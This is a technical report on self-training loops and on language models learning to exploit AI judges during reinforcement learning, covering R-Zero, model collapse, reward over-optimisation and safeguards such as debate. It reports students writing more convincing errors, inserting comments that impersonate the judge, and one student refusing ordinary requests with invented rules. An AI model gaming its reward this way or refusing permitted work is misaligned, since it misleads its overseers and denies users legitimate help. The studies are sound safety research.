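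This process does not directly train the model to judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and can be exploited. To address this, the Meta-Rewarding method adds a "meta-judge" that evaluates the judgements, so the model can train on them as well. The same model answers, judges the answers and evaluates the judgements, so all three steps may share a bias that none of them corrects. Meta-Rewarding includes a separate measure against one such bias, a preference for long answers.

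Other methods connect the judge to a signal from outside the pair. *Cooper* (2025) updates the student and its reward model together and relies on rule-based checks, which are rarely wrong when they accept an answer. *Cooper* reports that this reduces exploitation of the reward model. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent and an evaluator of its individual steps on the same rollouts. For the first few passes over the data, the agent learns only from whether it completed the task. The evaluator's scores take over after the evaluator has trained long enough to catch up.

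A developer can also train the model that writes the rubrics and freeze the judge that applies them. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the student for a block of updates while the rubric writer is fixed, then trains the rubric writer for a block using the student's latest answers, and repeats. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also alternates, but uses one model with 8 billion weights as both student and rubric writer, and a frozen model with 1.7 billion weights to apply the rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both roles at every step. Its judge scores every answer against every rubric, and a rubric gets a higher reward when it separates the answers better.

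Freezing the judge means that one fewer model changes during training, but it does not ensure that the rubrics measure quality. A criterion about length, for example, could separate a set of answers very well without measuring how good they are. Frequent updates also cause a problem, because each one gives the student a new objective. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that training a student against a series of reward models makes convergence harder.

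### One model sets the problems

All these loops still need prompts from somewhere. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write those too. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger trains for five GRPO steps while the Solver's weights stay fixed.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
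3. The most common answer becomes the label. A problem stays in the dataset only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the label.
4. The Solver trains on these problems for 15 GRPO steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is

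$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{\text{similar problems in the batch}}{\text{batch size}}\right)$$

Before any penalty for similar problems, the Challenger receives a reward of 0 for a problem if all ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 1 if five agree. The penalty discourages the Challenger from repeating a single good problem.

The method's weak point is its labels, which are the Solver's most common answers and can be wrong. Suppose the Challenger writes the pictures problem, and the Solver gives the wrong answer, 31, six times and 41 four times. The label becomes 31, the problem passes the filter, and the update makes the Solver more likely to repeat the mistake.

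Even so, the Solver improved at first. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, the average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to between 49.1 and 49.9 (the paper's tables differ). Training on human-labelled problems gave 50.6. Problems from an untrained Challenger brought the Solver to 45.0, so about a third of the gain did not depend on training the Challenger. Performance then fell. The table also includes a version in which one model filled both roles, and it uses Gemini's answers to check the labels.

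| Round | Two models: mathematics score | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. The labels grew less accurate as the problems became harder. In a separate check of the first three rounds, GPT-4o rated more of the labels correct, but that share still fell from 79% to 63%.

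Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. In the second round, 53% of its labels were correct, compared with 56% for the 4-billion-weight model, which kept improving. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Solver was also losing variety or amplifying its own biases. Larger models took longer to decline, but models of every size eventually did.

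An outside check can replace the vote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets and solves programming tasks, and running the code determines the correct result. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the two models alternate as in R-Zero, but answering the questions requires searching for information, so the loop relies on an external search system. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge along with the challenger and solver. The method starts from predefined preference pairs, so the judge has at least some fixed standard.

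### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

The Solver may give conflicting answers because a problem is usefully difficult or because it is badly worded, and R-Zero's reward for the Challenger does not distinguish the two. A more direct approach is to reward the teacher for how much the student learns. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) proposed this as a general method, in which the teacher might choose the next task or adjust the size of the student's updates.

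SOAR (Sundaram et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models. The teacher writes practice questions, the student trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on a set of hard, real problems. According to *GASP* (2026), SOAR uses the real problems only for this measurement. The real problems also keep the pair from drifting, because the teacher gets no reward for questions that only help the student answer similar ones.

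The measurement is expensive. For a reimplementation, *CompassPlay* (2026) gives these steps for each update of the teacher:

1. The teacher writes four groups of 64 questions.
2. A copy of the student trains on one group for ten reinforcement learning steps. The program tests the copy on the real problems and then restores the original weights. It does this four times for each group.
3. Every question in a group receives the same reward, the group's gain in accuracy.

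One teacher update takes 16 training runs and 17 tests, and 20 updates took 109 processor-hours. Repeating the runs helps because small gains are hard to measure. If a student solves 10% of 100 reference problems, the standard error of a single test is 3 percentage points, so a real improvement of 1 or 2 points could easily go unnoticed. The shared reward is also imprecise, because one excellent question raises the reward for 63 mediocre ones.

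### Model collapse

When a model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, quality can decline even if every generation fits its data as well as possible. Shumailov and colleagues named this decline "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. The models first lost the rarer parts of the original distribution, and later generations produced increasingly poor text. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data.

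A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows the mechanism. Each generation draws *n* samples from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* on average. After *g* generations,

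$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_g^2\big] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{g} \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, leaving 37% of the original after 100 generations. A few sequences that keep much more of their variance raise this average, and in a typical sequence only about 13% remains. The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

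Larger samples only slow this process. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its initial value. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that proves a similar result for Gaussians, concludes that the remedy is to keep some real data and that even 1% changes the outcome qualitatively.

### Keeping the real data

The calculation assumes that new data replace the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that the models do not collapse if each generation trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated. The error then levels off instead of growing.

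The difference is easy to calculate if each generation estimates only the mean of a Gaussian whose variance σ² it knows. With replacement, every generation adds a new sampling error of the same size. With accumulation, generation *k* trains on *k* batches, so the newest batch's error counts for only 1/*k* of the estimate. The expected squared errors after *g* generations are

$$\text{replacement: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,g \qquad\qquad \text{accumulation: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{g}\frac{1}{k^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

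After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and 1.63 times if it is added to the earlier data. With more generations, the second figure approaches π²/6, about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named for this limit, also finds that training can avoid collapse without identifying which examples are real.

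*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. It compares each model with one trained on the same total amount of real data. By that standard, accumulation also fails in the example above, because the pool holds 10,000 samples after 100 generations, and 10,000 real samples would give an error 163 times smaller. The synthetic samples added no information about the true mean, but they did not make the error grow without limit.

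Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) argues that a constant share of real data can be sufficient to avoid collapse without being necessary, because when data accumulate, the error stays bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) considers the case where new real data arrive in every generation, and derives how much weight training must give them to prevent collapse.

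### Filtering by a verifier

Developers of language models often filter synthetic data rather than add new real data, since an accurate filter can make a student more reliable than its teacher. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies repeated training with such a filter, or verifier, in linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. It finds that whether filtering helps in the short term depends on the number of synthetic samples and on the verifier's bias and selectivity.

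A bell curve again shows why bias matters over many rounds. Suppose the model's outputs start with mean 0 and variance 1. The verifier's favourite value is *v*, and its chance of accepting an output falls off around *v* like a bell curve with variance 4. With unlimited samples, the distribution after *g* rounds has

$$\text{mean} = v\,\frac{g}{g+4} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{4}{g+4}$$

The mean moves halfway to *v* after four rounds and three quarters of the way after twelve, and the outputs become less varied. The shift is an improvement if *v* is closer to the truth than the original mean was. Otherwise, the model takes on the verifier's error.

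An exact check, such as running a program, avoids the bias, but the training data can still lose variety. If a valid method appears in 1% of the correct solutions, a sample of 100 correct solutions misses it 37% of the time. The developer can also filter the tasks. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one model proposes programs, a computer runs them to obtain the true outputs, and a "data gate" controls which tasks enter the other model's training pool.

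### How closely fine-tuning fits the theory

Some of the assumptions hold for fine-tuning, since SFT uses maximum likelihood and its datasets are finite. But complete replacement of the original data is uncommon. SPIN keeps the original answers in every round, and GAD keeps the teacher's answers. R-Zero comes closest to complete replacement, since its problems and labels all come from the two models.

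The Gaussian model is also fitted from scratch in each generation, while a fine-tuned model starts with weights that already contain much of what it learned from human text. Many methods penalise the student for moving far from a reference model. The starting weights and the penalty should both slow a collapse, although neither adds new information about the task.

A loss of 1% per generation is negligible over the three or four rounds in these experiments. However, developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely. For a Gaussian, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the variance by 0.8 each generation, leaving 33% of the original variance after five generations. Reinforcement learning also concentrates probability on high-scoring answers.

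Gaussian sampling error is therefore much too slow to explain R-Zero's decline in the fourth round. Rewarding the Solver for agreeing with its own most common answer could reduce variety and reinforce mistakes much faster. Huang and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these two effects, such as correcting the labels while leaving the rest of the loop unchanged.

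## How does a model learn to exploit its judge?

R-Zero's Solver could earn rewards for wrong answers because many of its labels were wrong. The same can happen with any judge that makes mistakes, because reinforcement learning encourages an overrated answer as strongly as one that deserved the same score. In judge exploitation, the judge's scores rise while true quality does not. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the student sometimes produces an answer that the judge overrates.

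In some runs, quality improves and then declines while the judge's scores keep rising. In others, the judge accepts more and more answers but accuracy never improves. Stopping early helps only in the first case, where there is an improvement to preserve.

### Measuring exploitation

The judge's scores can rise because the student is improving or because it is exploiting the judge. To tell which, a developer needs a gold-standard check, a measure of quality that is not used as the training reward. In mathematics, this is usually a list of correct answers that neither the student nor the judge has access to.

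Suppose the judge either accepts or rejects each answer. Its false-positive rate *F* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and *C* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. If the student's accuracy is *a*, then

$$\text{acceptance} = aC + (1-a)F \qquad\qquad \text{acceptance} - a = (1-a)F - a(1-C)$$

If a student model answers 20% of problems correctly, and its judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, the judge accepts 71% of all answers. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 90% of them, overall acceptance rises to 91% even though the student solves no more problems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the gap between acceptance and accuracy as its main measure of exploitation. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

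Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead track the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The correlation is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. They count a fall in this correlation as exploitation, even when it falls because the judge starts rejecting correct answers.

### Quality that rises and then falls

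Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of these labels and then optimised a student against each one. The student's gold score rose at first and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

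The team used reinforcement learning and also best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the student's weights alone, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original student, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

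The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, drops to 0.75 when *d* is 3 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. Choosing the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the score peaks at about 148 answers and has dropped to 0.75 by about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

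Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. They reach this conclusion because random errors in the reward do not explain the fall. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, so a higher reward still predicts a better answer.

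The larger student exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller one. Students with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores. However, the team compared only two sizes and did not think these models could manipulate a reward model strategically. The team warns that the formulas may fail for models that can.

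The safe amount of optimisation also depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true improvement from *M* comparisons when the student may move a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and *p* is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks fitting the reward model's errors. Raising *pM* from 1,000 to a million increases the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5, and the largest possible gain by only 38%. The derivation assumes the qualities of different answers are independent, but the predicted shape also fitted experiments with a gold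 model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall when a language model was the judge. They trained a student comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The student's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%. The judge was therefore useful at first, but the researchers could locate the peak only because they had the correct answers, and a developer working on a task without them would not know when to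 stop training.

### Acceptance that rises without improvement

Zhou found a case in which training on the model's own judgments never improved its accuracy. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answered problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by requiring an output format that suppressed its reasoning. The model was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou instead chose the preferred answers by checking them against the correct ones, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the acceptance rate did not inflate.

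Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the student's wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. The student had evidently learned to write more convincing errors, not just errors that exploited quirks of its own judgement. However, when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both student and judge, acceptance became inflated in only three of five runs.

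Wang studied separate, frozen judges. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They were given the problem and the student's solution but no reference answer. Wang trained 12 combinations of student and judge with GRPO and tested the students on 200 held-out problems. The table shows some of the results after 150 steps. It also includes two runs per student that used answer correctness as the reward.

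| Student's weights | Source of reward | Accuracy, before and after | Acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo judge, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen judge, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen judge, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5 billion | Correct answers | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5 billion | Llama judge, 3 billion | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
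| 1.5 billion | Qwen judge, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5 billion | Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points for any combination at any check during training.

The runs with correct answers show how much of this the judges caused. On a larger set of 500 problems, these runs raised the bigger student's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). That student could have improved, so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to them. The smaller student gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved in 150 steps under any reward. But its collapse under the weakest judges was due to them, because training on correct answers caused no such drop.

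The Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the hardest judge to fool in the study, accepted 31, a wrong sum, as the answer to the pictures problem and gave the solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1. It had to answer yes or no immediately, without working through the arithmetic. Most of the accepted errors were similarly ordinary. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the grading program had marked wrong, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 first went wrong with an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. In most combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not.

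A developer who watched only the training rollouts could have mistaken these runs for successes. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen judge, the accuracy of the smaller student's rollouts rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. But rollouts involve random sampling, and training had mostly made the student more likely to write the answers it already gave most often. After 50 steps, its accuracy had risen by 13 points with random sampling, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most probable token.

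### How deep exploitation goes

Wang measured the depth of exploitation by comparing the judge's false-positive rate *F* late in training with its initial value $F_0$:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

An *h* of 0 means that wrong answers fool the judge no more often than at the start, and 1 means that all of them do. For the 0.5-billion-weight student and the 3-billion-weight Qwen judge, *F* rose from about 0.27 to 0.86, so *h* was about 0.8.

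Better judges were exploited less deeply. Wang measured a judge's initial quality as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between this quality and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A judge's size alone did not determine the result. For the smaller student, *h* was 0.37 with the 7-billion-weight Qwen judge, 0.67 with an 8-billion-weight Llama judge and 0.85 with a 7-billion-weight OLMo judge.

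The judge's lead in ability over its student seemed to matter less. The 3-billion-weight Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small student than the 7-billion-weight one had over the larger student, yet the small student began exploiting its judge 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two influences statistically. The study also hardly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the student is more capable than its judge, because only one judge was smaller than its student and it solved the problems about equally well.

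Wang's study was also limited to one benchmark, one judge prompt, small models and judges that could not reason before deciding, with two to four runs per combination. The combinations share students and judges, which makes the interval around −0.69 too narrow. The program that checked the answers was wrong on 17 of the 300 Wang reviewed. Claude Opus 5.5 did the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang states that he checked all the numbers.

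### Which weakness a student finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a developer would like to know before training which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the judge's false-positive rate is only half of the answer. A student cannot earn rewards from a pattern that it never writes. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards that it can expect to earn in one training step:

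$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times F$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the rate at which the starting student produces the pattern, and *F* is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The table shows three invented patterns in a run with 256 responses per step.

| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
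| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 3% | 10% | 0.8 |

A should spread first because it earns the most rewards. Testing the judge alone would suggest B instead, and counting the student's outputs would suggest C.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of response that contain no real solution but that some judges accept. The student was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and the seven judges could compare its answers with the correct ones. On its own, the student wrote such responses only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the amounts varied between runs. The researchers calculated every exposure before reinforcement learning began.

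Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting rate in only 2. In five runs, the first pattern to spread was like pattern A, with neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting rate. Exposure also predicted when exploitation started. According to the team's fitted formula, it starts after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so pattern A would start to spread after about 90 steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps.

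The team then made predictions for ten new runs. In six of them, it seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the starting rate predicted the other. Exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had fixed that weakness. Exploitation still occurred in all four, and exposure predicted the correct pattern in three, while the false-positive rate alone did so in none.

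Exposure describes the starting student, so it does not predict what happens after the first pattern has spread. Once pattern A appears in most responses, the average reward in a group approaches 0.6. Pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, then earns more than the average and can take over if the student still writes it. In all six runs where a second pattern spread later, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

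One of Lyu and colleagues' results seems to conflict with Wang's finding about better judges. They compared two closely related judges, which classified the student's ordinary answers with 97.9% and 93.3% accuracy. On hard problems, students exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The likely explanation is that the judges faced different material in the two studies. Wang measured judge quality on ordinary solutions, and ordinary wrong solutions later fooled the judges. Lyu and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary answers, but the outputs that exploited their judges almost never appear among such answers, so that accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge will respond to them.

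The seeding also limits what the experiment shows, because no exploitation occurred within 300 steps in three comparison runs without it. The results therefore show which pattern spreads first when the student already produces several, not how often exploitation arises naturally. The detectors also covered only known patterns, and a larger student might produce others.

### Why hard prompts are riskier

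In this study, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original student had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded main runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones, which the student had solved in five to seven of eight attempts. Even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not spread on the easy problems.

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain the difference. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers and gives each of them a reward of 1, an accepted answer's advantage is

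$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

| Accepted answers in a group of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

On a hard problem, a worthless response that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only accepted answer in its group, and it then receives the full 2.47. On an easy problem, where five correct solutions are also accepted, it receives 0.54. If the judge rejects the worthless response, the student's penalty is small when most of the group has failed and large when most of the group has succeeded.

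Whether a pattern spreads therefore depends on how its acceptance rate compares with that of the student's other answers. Its average advantage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{F - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. If a judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers that use a pattern, that pattern gets a value of +1.0 on the hard problems, so training encourages it. On the easy problems its value is −0.08, so training slightly discourages it.

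The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which could explain part of the contrast. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would reduce the imbalance but not remove it. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted answer to a hard problem would still get about twice the advantage of an accepted answer to an easy one.

Zhou's experiments suggest that difficulty also matters without GRPO. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the student's accuracy reached 74 points when the student solved 20% of the problems. In a version with full reasoning, where the student started at 84%, the gap was 9 points, since a student that is usually right writes few wrong answers for the judge to accept. Developers still need hard problems, because when a student solves a problem on all eight attempts, every reward is the same, every advantage is zero,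 and the student learns nothing from it under GRPO.

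## Which safeguards against judge exploitation work?

Developers have tried safeguards that still allow training on hard prompts, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in one setting in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a strong model in place of people. Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights to predict these scores, then used them as judges while training three students with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

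Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. The prompts were general instructions, such as requests for essays, and most had no single correct answer. The team also had gpt-oss-120b score the students' answers to 1,000 other prompts, but did not use those scores in the reward.

### Larger judges, KL penalties and rubrics

The first judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most students eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the largest judge.

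Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO's standard KL penalty, which penalizes the student for moving away from the starting model. They tested weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with the largest judge and the Llama student, and the student exploited the judge at every setting. Liu and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues had also found no measurable benefit from the penalty when performance was measured by the gold standard.

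The earlier formula for the ideal result of training an image generator on a reward suggests why. With the penalty's weight β in place of γ, a lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$. GRPO measures that lead in standard deviations. If a deceptive answer keeps a lead of one standard deviation and β is 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, so a trick that began in 1 of 10,000 answers would end up in about 69% of them. A heavier penalty would stop the trick, but it would hold back a genuine improvement with the same lead just as much.

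Giving the largest judge rubrics did not stop students from exploiting it either. The team had gpt-oss-120b write a separate rubric for each instruction and gave these to the judge during both its training and the students'. The judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.82 to 89.72, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues trained other judges to reason before scoring, using SFT on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, followed by GRPO. With judges of 4 and 8 billion weights, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the students kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

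The Llama student learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite invented rules against them and praise its own refusals, and it did so consistently in the 100 or so answers the researchers inspected. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included a penalty for manipulative answers, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions did not solve the problem.

The deception also worked on a different model, GPT-4.1, which served as the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On the creative writing prompts, the Llama student scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. The two Qwen students did not reach that level. Another Llama student, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, gave similarly deceptive answers and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

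A gold-standard check that is itself a model can therefore be fooled, and its rising scores then make exploitation look like progress. The table compares five of the judges:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the students' gold-standard scores keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, no reasoning | 87.82 | No |
| 14 billion weights, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | No |
| 8 billion weights, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.99 | No |
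| 4 billion weights, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.94 | Yes |
| 8 billion weights, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.34 | Yes |

The third and fourth judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well but led to opposite results. Only judges that had learned from its reasoning produced students that could fool it. These judges had probably picked up its weaknesses too, so tricks that worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. If so, a gold-standard check should come from a source as unlike the judge as possible.

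Longer reasoning also led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reasoned for about 43 tokens were exploited more severely than those that used about 200, and judges that used about 980 did best. But gpt-oss-120b was itself deceived, so these scores cannot establish that reasoning makes a judge safer. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. The team used as many processors to run them as to train the students.

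### Debate

In debate, the judge sees an argument against each solution before deciding. Kenton and colleagues, whose judge-only run appears earlier in this report, had the student write a solution and then, with a different prompt, a short argument against it. The judge read both and voted eight times. The solution earned the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the opposing argument earned 1 − *r*. Both rewards trained the same weights.

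On the pictures problem, a judge on its own might accept the wrong answer, 31, in six of eight votes. If an opponent points out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, the judge might accept it in only one. The wrong solution's reward would then fall from 0.75 to 0.125, and the opponent would earn 0.875.

With debate, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More usefully, accuracy stayed near the peak as training continued. Without debate, the student began inserting comments that posed as the judge's or an opponent's, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues did not see this behaviour late in debate training.

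The opponent can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew long and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training without such limits will normally lead to exploitation. They also report that in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which used a similar setting, accuracy rose while the opponent misled the judge with spurious criticisms.

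An extra round in which the student answers the criticism can help a weak judge. When the judge was barred from reasoning and limited to a reply of fewer than 50 words, this round brought accuracy almost up to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. However, the arguments got worse. The opponent invented quotations from the solution, and the replies used capital letters and accusations.

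The opponent also had to keep learning, because results with a frozen opponent were no better than with the judge alone. Debate needs more training steps, since only about half of each batch trains the student to write solutions and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. The experiments covered only mathematics problems with definite answers, so they do not show whether debate works for essays, where the opponent may have no clear error to point to.

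### Groups of judges

Kenton and colleagues' judge-only student exploited its judge even though the reward averaged eight votes. Averaging repeated votes reduces random variation, but if a judge has a 90% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, its votes will still average close to 90%.

Different judges may make different mistakes, so requiring several to agree can filter out more wrong answers. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. Rewarding only the answers that all three accept reduces the share of wrong answers rewarded from 30% to 2.7%, but it also reduces the share of correct answers rewarded from 95% to 86%.

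The judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. If 10% of wrong answers fool all three judges and the judges' other errors are independent, the group accepts about 11% of wrong answers. That is still a large improvement at the start of training, and it lowers the exposure of most patterns. But training will then make answers that exploit the shared weaknesses more common. Two findings suggest that such weaknesses exist. Zhou's student became better at fooling judges not used in its training, and Liu and colleagues' students fooled judges from two model families.

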